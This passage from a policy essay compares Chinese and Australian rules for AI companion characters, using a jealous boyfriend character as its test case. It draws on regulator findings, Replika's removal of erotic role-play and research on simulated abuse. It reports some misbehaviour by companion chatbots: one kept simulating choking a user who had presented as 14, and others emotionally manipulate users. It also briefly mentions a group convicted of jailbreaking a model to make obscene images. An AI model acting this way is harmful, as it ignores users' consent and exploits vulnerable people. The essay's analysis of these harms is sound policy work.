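The developers appealed. In January 2026 the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned the hearing to wait for expert opinions on the technology, as Zhang (2026) reports in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. The appeal still appears to be undecided, so the higher court may reject the first court's reasoning.

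A court in Zhejiang province later sentenced six people who had bypassed a model's safety controls and produced hundreds of thousands of obscene images, according to *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026). The group sold the images themselves, so its responsibility is easier to establish than that of a company whose customers help write each scene.

### Australia's codes

The eSafety Commissioner is Australia's online safety regulator. Industry groups draft codes of practice, which eSafety can enforce once it has registered them. Nine Age-Restricted Material Codes cover content unsuitable for children, such as pornography, high-impact violence and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Three, including the one for search engines, took effect on 27 December 2025, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*. The other six cover social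 media, app stores and most other online services. eSafety registered them on 9 September 2025, and they took effect on 9 March 2026.

An earlier draft of Australia's codes did not apply its companion chatbot measures to chatbots inside social media and messaging services. eSafety objected, and the registered social media code covers companion features. The Australian codes also cover standalone companions, some of which fall outside Britain's Online Safety Act.

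A companion service's two main options under the codes are to prevent its characters from producing the restricted material or to use appropriate age assurance to keep children away from it. The service must also provide crisis and mental health information. The codes don't prescribe a method of age assurance or require government identification, according to eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026). eSafety looks for systemic failures and doesn't pursue every case of a child getting through.

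If a company disobeys a direction to comply, a court can impose a penalty of up to A$49.5 million (about US$33 million), roughly a thousand times the largest fine under the Chinese measures.

The codes restrict certain types of content, but not jealousy. A 14-year-old could talk to a possessive Ryan who avoided sex, serious violence and self-harm, but not to the "toxic boyfriend" who urges users not to eat. The codes also contain no general rule against manipulation, although the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said in March 2026 that companions are "developed with emotional manipulation in mind" (Cyber Daily, *AI giants face fines of $49.5m if tech isn't child-safe*, 2026).

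### What four companies told the regulator

On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Glimpse.AI, which makes the companion app Nomi. It announced them a week later. The companies had to explain how they had protected children between July and September 2025, and faced penalties of up to A$825,000 a day if they didn't reply. The notices did not accuse them of breaking the law.

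eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, summarises the replies. None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings or on users' own statements of their age.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Directed users to help when they mentioned self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |
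| Checked replies for self-harm content | On all relevant models | On the models it hosted | On some models | No |
| Later change in Australia | Age checks, and no chat for under-18s | Paying users only | Promised more age assurance | Withdrew |

eSafety did not test these claims, so the companies' safeguards may be weaker than their answers suggest. Chai disputes part of the picture, since it says that a separate model answered users who intended to harm themselves and gave them "resources". Even Character.AI had only 16 moderators, or more than a million users for each one if it had about 20 million users.

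eSafety also asked whether the companies used sentiment analysis, software that judges whether a text is positive or negative, to notice when a conversation was going badly. None did. Chai said it avoided the method deliberately because it doesn't suit fiction, and tried to identify what the user intended instead. The objection is reasonable, because a good tragedy and a real crisis can contain equally sad sentences. It doesn't excuse a company from looking for the real crisis.

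Other companies or online communities had adapted about two-thirds of Character.AI's models, and all of Chub AI's came from communities. eSafety accepts that a company may not know how somebody else trained a model, but still holds the company responsible for filtering users' messages and the model's replies. Like the Shanghai court, eSafety puts responsibility on the company that runs the service.

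Chub AI withdrew from Australia by blocking users there. eSafety presents this as one of the improvements since its notices, but according to its own report, the block began on 1 October 2025, about two weeks before eSafety sent the notices. Earlier contact with the regulator or the approaching codes may have contributed to the withdrawal. Before the block, Chub AI told Australians who searched for some characters, "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN". A VPN makes a user appear to be in another country, so it may also get round the block.

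The notices alone probably don't explain the other changes either. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s that same October, under pressure from American lawsuits. Chai stopped offering free chats in Australia by 8 March 2026, the day before the codes took effect, which suggests that the codes influenced it more than the notices did. Requiring a subscription may deter some children, but it doesn't verify users' ages.

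In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 8% had ever used an AI companion and 5% had used Character.AI. The 8% figure is far below the American estimate of 52% for teenagers. Much of the difference is probably because the Australian survey included younger children and counted general assistants separately.

### A new duty towards children

On 25 November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services, including AI chatbots, to act in advance to reduce the risk of serious harm. The maximum penalty is 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The opposition has promised to repeal the law if it wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador objected that the law's "vaguely defined" harms would lead platforms to censor lawful speech.

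In October the lower house added a rule about companions. It covers material or conduct that "simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters a child's dependence" in place of human relationships, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). If the final Act keeps that wording, Ryan could break the rule by telling a 14-year-old that her sister doesn't love her the way he does. A kind boyfriend character would not break the Australian rule just by being a boyfriend, though he would break China's. A school bully character would not break the Australian rule either, because he doesn't simulate intimacy.

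### Behaviour or access?

The table applies the rules to the same five kinds of conduct. The last column assumes that the Australian Act keeps the October wording.

| What the character does | China, adult user | China, minor | Australia, adult | Australia, child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays a romantic partner | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed unless he fosters dependence |
| Insults the user | Forbidden if it damages dignity and mental health | Same as for adults | Allowed | No specific rule |
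| Keeps talking when the user asks to exit | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if it simulates intimacy and fosters dependence |
| Turns the user against friends | Forbidden if it creates dependence and damages real relationships | Same as for adults | Allowed | Forbidden if it simulates intimacy and fosters dependence |
| Plays a sexually explicit scene | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Company must prevent it or keep children out |

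China regulates how characters behave towards all users and also limits minors' access. Australia's codes don't restrict how a character behaves once the user has passed an age check, and its new Act would regulate that behaviour only towards children.

The Chinese rules require much more of a company's software than the Australian ones, because a platform has to recognise manipulation in every conversation, whereas in Australia it can check a user's age once. Even CompanionGuard, a filter built for companion chats, was poor at recognising manipulation. A Chinese company with a similar filter would miss many violations or block many harmless scenes, so it might be safest not to offer Ryan at all.

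## Could a rule protect users without banning dark fiction for adults?

A rule could mostly protect users without banning dark fiction for adults. A company can keep children away from Ryan, let adults leave him whenever they want, and stop using his jealousy to sell subscriptions, without rewriting him for the adults who enjoy him. The hardest person to protect is an adult who chose Ryan and is now in crisis, because the company has to notice real distress in a private conversation full of fictional distress. Banning characters like Ryan would remove that problem, but the evidence that playing out abuse makes people more accepting of it is too weak to justify banning them for all adults.

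### The case for leaving Ryan alone

Adults don't have to explain why they want to buy a novel about a woman who falls in love with her kidnapper. Supporters of permissive role-play can argue that the same should apply to role-play with Ryan, because he is fictional and the user knows it.

Role-play also has uses that a novel lacks. Kieserman and colleagues describe a Character.AI user who wrote on Reddit about replaying situations that had previously triggered mental health episodes. The user felt safe because nobody could get hurt, and considered the role-play an important part of recovery. Someone who once lived with a man like Ryan could role-play with the character to practise refusing or leaving.

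Boyfriend characters on Character.AI range from supportive to abusive, according to *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025). Other characters let users rehearse coming out as transgender, or comfort users during an autistic meltdown. In many of the scenes about mental health, someone discovers that the user is struggling and forces them to accept help. A broad rule against coercive or distressing scenes could remove these uses along with the abusive ones.

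Some therapists use a similar method. *Contextual negation by moral opposition* (Mulert, 2026), a philosophy paper on simulated violence, describes treatment in which patients confront a realistic deepfake of their abuser while a therapist controls what it says. Nobody controls what Ryan says in this way, so the comparison supports the idea of rehearsal but doesn't show that rehearsing alone is safe. One user's account also can't show how often rehearsal helps.

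Kieserman and colleagues warn that users may move to less regulated platforms if a company limits its characters too much. This could put them at greater risk, because a large platform usually has at least some moderators and crisis messages, while a model downloaded to a user's own computer has neither.

### What happened when Replika removed erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's maker, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, companions that had returned users' advances now replied, "let's change the subject".

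The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* quotes Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, as saying the company did not see how to make unfiltered chat "really safe for everyone". Users replied that Replika's advertisements had promised erotic content. One man told Reuters, in *Limits on erotic roleplay sparks backlash among AI chat app users*, that the change was "like losing a relationship". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

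*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* compares 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

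The researchers found no similar rise in negative posts around the same date in 2022, or around another Replika update in June 2023. They read 100 posts that software had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research that found Replika's change provoked stronger signs of loss than OpenAI's later switch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

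The people who post on such forums are probably among the most attached users, and even after the change, fewer than 1% of posts mentioned mental health problems. The researchers accept that the posts can't establish cause, so they ran an experiment in which 320 users of AI companions imagined an update. Participants rated how much they would mourn their original companion from 0 to 100. The average was 8.5 when the companion stayed the same and 50.6 when it became cold and rejected them. The average for the cold companion fell to 39.0 if they could restore the old version. People may not predict their own reactions accurately, but the results fit what Replika users wrote.

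A sudden change to a character can therefore hurt people who are attached to it. This is a good reason to give them notice or let them keep the existing character. It is a much weaker argument against rules for new characters, because nobody is attached to those yet.

Other users had never wanted erotic role-play. Namvarpour and colleagues report a review by a user who said Replika kept sexualising them in role-play even after they said they were a minor. A single policy for willing adults, unwilling adults and children would fail some of them, whether it allowed or removed erotic role-play.

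### What Ryan can do that a villain in a novel can't

Unlike a villain in a novel, Ryan can use his user's name and refer to the sister, at least until those messages drop out of his context. If the user doesn't respond to an accusation, he can switch to tenderness. The role-play also has no set ending, as a novel does, because Ryan can always reply again.

Some people find this hard to resist. Kieserman and colleagues saw Reddit screenshots showing more than 19 hours of Character.AI use in a day. One user, hoping to feel less lonely, averaged almost seven hours a day and ended up lonelier. Many of these posts come from discussions of "addiction", so they describe extreme cases. Other users in the same discussions were grateful for an escape from difficult lives.

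In their report on violence against women and girls, which the public funder UK Research and Innovation paid for, McGlynn and colleagues distinguish chatbots that start abuse themselves from chatbots that help a user abuse someone, act out abuse with the user, or make abuse seem normal. Ryan would be starting the abuse if he turned against a user who had chosen a gentle boyfriend, but acting it out with a user who wanted a controlling one.

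They argue that acting out rape, incest or child abuse lets users rehearse it and can make them less sensitive to it. A character who plays along may also make violence seem ordinary, and personal, immersive scenes may have a stronger effect than standard pornography. If the company trains its model on these chats, the model could become more likely to produce similar scenes for other people. They also object that Chub AI treats violence against women as a genre by offering "domestic abuse" as a standard tag for characters.

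Characters can fail to recognize when a user withdraws consent. In one test by Common Sense Media, a character simulated choking a user who had presented as a 14-year-old. When the user described losing consciousness, the character treated it as part of the scene. This is a serious fault even in a product for adults, because a user who really wants to stop may use the same words as a frightened character.

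English law already has an offence that resembles Ryan's behaviour. Controlling or coercive behaviour in a relationship is a crime if it seriously affects the victim, for example by isolating them or making them anxious. But the offence requires a personal connection between offender and victim, and McGlynn and colleagues doubt that a relationship with a chatbot counts.

Mulert argues that simulating rape is disrespectful to real victims, regardless of any effect on behaviour, unless the setting affirms the freedom that rape violates. Human partners can provide such a setting by agreeing limits and a safe word (a word that stops the scene immediately) and by looking after each other afterwards. A sex robot built for simulated rape can't, because there is no second person for the user to respect.

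Unlike the user Mulert discusses, who plays the attacker, Ryan's user plays the target, so the person whose freedom matters is real. Stopping the role-play when the user asks would respect that freedom. Mulert's argument therefore supports giving the user a reliable way to stop more than it supports banning Ryan. It gives stronger grounds for banning characters based on real victims. Mulert thinks that acting out the rape of a real, named woman is wrong even between consenting partners, because she has not agreed to it.

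### Does acting out abuse make it seem normal?

McGlynn and colleagues searched more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls, half of them about Replika. Their concern about rehearsal is plausible, but so few studies can't show how often it happens, so people on both sides look to older media.

Violent video games are the best-studied comparison. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships...* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) combined 28 samples, with about 21,000 young people in total, to measure the link between violent gaming and later aggression. The average correlation was 0.059, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That would explain less than half of 1% of the differences in aggression. In the studies that followed the most good research practices, the correlation was 0.012, which is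 statistically indistinguishable from zero. The link was also slightly weaker over longer periods, which counts against the idea that small effects build up.

Drummond and colleagues decided in advance to treat any link below 0.10 as too small to matter. An earlier review had reported a link of 0.078 as meaningful. The dispute continues in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, which replies to critics who object, among other things, to scoring each player by the most violent game that player named.

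These results make it less likely that pretending to be violent turns many people violent, but they are little help in judging Ryan. Players of violent games usually practise attacking, while Ryan's user practises being controlled. The main risk is that the user comes to see jealousy as proof of love, or finds it harder to leave a partner who behaves like Ryan, and the studies measured only aggression.

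Pornography is closer in subject, because it can combine sex with violence against women. But if people who watch violent pornography are more hostile towards women, the pornography may have made them so, or they may have chosen it because they already were. The viewer also watches other people, whereas Ryan speaks to his user directly. Studies of pornography could suggest which attitudes to measure in role-play users, but researchers would still need to measure them.

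Mulert cites a study in which people who act out domination or violence with consenting partners were less likely to believe myths about rape or blame victims than college students and online survey participants were. This suggests that acting out violence doesn't necessarily lead people to accept it in real life, though these communities also teach strict rules about consent, and their members may have rejected such myths before joining. But in a survey of 1,440 American students, the roughly 10% who had taken part in consensual role-play of non-consensual sex were more likely than the others to have recently experienced violence from a partner. Some may have found the role-play empowering, while others may have felt pressure to agree to it.

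Future studies will also have to account for fans who want to defend their hobby. In *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) told some participants that the researchers hoped to confirm that violent games increase aggression, and told others that the researchers hoped to find no effect. Habitual players appeared less aggressive when they thought the researchers wanted to blame games. People who enjoy Ryan might similarly play down any harm if they thought a study could lead to a ban.

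### Six rules and three users

The table applies six kinds of rule to Ryan. It assumes that the ban on manipulation covers only pressure outside the story, and that companies follow the rules as well as they can.

| Rule | A 15-year-old | An adult who chose Ryan | An adult who chose Ryan and is now in crisis | What the company must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age limit | Loses Ryan if the check works | Keeps him after an age check | Gets no help | The user's age |
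| Ban on abusive characters | Loses Ryan | Loses Ryan | Loses Ryan, perhaps suddenly | What each character is like |
| Ban on manipulation outside the story | Can leave easily, but Ryan is still controlling | Keeps Ryan and can leave easily | Can leave easily, but nobody notices the crisis | When the user has left the story |
| Risk assessment with audit | Benefits if the company fixes what it finds | Probably keeps Ryan, with some changes | Benefits if the tests include a crisis | How characters behave in tests |
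| Liability for creators | Benefits only if creators withdraw characters | May lose Ryan | May get compensation afterwards | Who wrote the character |
| Duty to step out of character at signs of distress | Gets help in a crisis, but otherwise keeps Ryan | Has some scenes interrupted | Gets a pause and an offer of help, if the software notices | Whether the distress is real |

An **age limit** works well for adult dark fiction because it leaves Ryan unchanged for adults. They lose some privacy, since they may have to prove their age to talk to a character they would rather keep secret. Teenagers lose more, because they can't talk to Ryan at all. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, some young people describe using "toxic" or traumatised characters to work through difficult emotions. A 15-year-old with a jealous boyfriend at school might learn something from arguing with Ryan.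 The study relies on users' own accounts of what they gain and does not show that the role-play improves their health, so it is weak grounds for giving teenagers access to Ryan. It better supports letting them keep gentler characters, which a general ban on role-play for minors would also remove.

A **ban on abusive characters** protects the 15-year-old without an age check, but it harms adults the most. Someone who enjoys dark romance would lose Ryan, and so would someone practising how to leave a man like him. An adult could also lose him during a crisis, as Replika's change suggests. Companies would have to decide whether each jealous husband was abusive enough to remove, and their safest choice would be to remove many.

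Narrower bans are easier to defend, because they can target harm that reaches beyond the story. A law can forbid characters that sexualise children or coach people to starve themselves without affecting Ryan. It can also forbid impersonation. McGlynn and colleagues describe an American man who made chatbots of a former friend on CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI. He gave one chatbot details such as where her husband worked and had another invite users to her home. Strangers then drove to her house. The courts convicted him of stalking.

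A **ban on manipulation** has to distinguish between Ryan's lines and the company's conduct. Banning every appeal to guilt would ban Ryan for everyone. A rule that covered only pressure outside the story would let adults keep a jealous character while protecting their right to leave. Ryan could still plead when the user's character goes to a party, but the app could not plead when the user closes it, send jealous notifications overnight, or offer a subscription in the middle of a quarrel.

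The company then needs to know when the user has left the story. A button marked "end scene" would be a more reliable signal than a message like "I have to sleep", which a model can misinterpret. The button should work outside the model so that Ryan can't respond to it. It would work like a safe word between partners, and the company would not need to know anything about the user's age or health. This isn't enough for a 15-year-old, who may still spend every evening with Ryan even if leaving is easy.

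Under **risk assessment with audit**, the company tests its characters, fixes what it can, and lets an outsider check the work. The rule doesn't define in advance which characters are acceptable. McGlynn and colleagues want mandatory assessments that specifically cover violence against women and girls. Kieserman and colleagues argue that companies will probably have to audit what the characters say, because a model writes the replies during the chat and nobody can review them beforehand.

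For Ryan, an auditor could simulate all three users and count how often he ignores a request to stop or discourages someone from getting help. The company would need data about Ryan's behaviour but not about any real person. The adult who chose him might notice only that he now stops when asked. But an audit protects users only if the company has to act on the result, and a platform without safety staff may find even a basic assessment difficult.

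**Liability for creators** puts much of the burden on the wrong people. Ryan's creator gave him a jealous personality but didn't write any of his replies. Kieserman and colleagues found that some Character.AI creators warn users in the greeting that creators don't fully control what the character will say. Users disagree about whether the company, the creator or the person chatting is responsible. Many creators may be teenagers. If creators could be sued over one bad conversation, careful ones would stop publishing dark characters, while anonymous ones might continue.

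Creators should still be held responsible for harm they intend, as in the stalking case. When nobody planned a harmful reply, the company is better placed to prevent the harm because it runs the model and can see the pattern across many chats. A possible precedent in English law is a case cited by McGlynn and colleagues, in which the Court of Appeal found that British Gas could be liable for harassment after its computer system sent a former customer threatening letters, apparently by mistake.

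All these rules work better if adults know what they are choosing. Kieserman and colleagues suggest a setting that hides intimate characters, as well as content tags and trigger warnings like those on the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own. They add that people may overlook warnings and that researchers don't yet know how well warnings prevent harm.

### When the adult who chose Ryan is in crisis

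Suppose the adult who chose Ryan has lost their job, stopped seeing friends and started to talk about dying. They passed the age check, read the label and know where the exit button is, but they may not want to use it because they now talk to Ryan more than to anyone else. Only a **duty to step out of character** is designed for this situation.

The duty depends on software that can tell a suicidal user from a user playing a suicidal character. Even a good detector would mostly interrupt people who are not in crisis, because crises are rare. If a million adults use a platform in a day and 1,000 are in crisis, software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would interrupt 900 people in crisis and 49,950 others. Fewer than one interruption in 50 would reach someone who needed it.

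With so many false alarms, the app should respond mildly to an alert. It could pause the scene, ask in plain words whether the user is all right, show where to get help, and then let them return to the scene. Most people would find this briefly annoying. Ending the chat or calling a relative would do far more damage when the software was wrong.

The message should probably come from the app, not from Ryan. If he suddenly turned cold and official, the user might feel rejected, as many Replika users did in 2023. But a lonely person might ignore a notice and listen to Ryan instead. Companies could test a version in which Ryan stays affectionate, stops being jealous and encourages the user to call the sister he used to resent. He should become jealous again only if the user is safe and asks for it.

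To do any of this, the company has to analyse intimate conversations for signs of illness, including conversations with adults who chose role-play because it felt private. It could limit the intrusion by running the check automatically, keeping no record of false alarms and never using the results for advertising or training. It could also ask adults to set their own limits before they start, as partners do before a violent scene. They could choose which words should stop the story and whether the app may check on them. Some people who refused the checks would later be in crisis, so lawmakers would have to decide whether an adult may refuse them.
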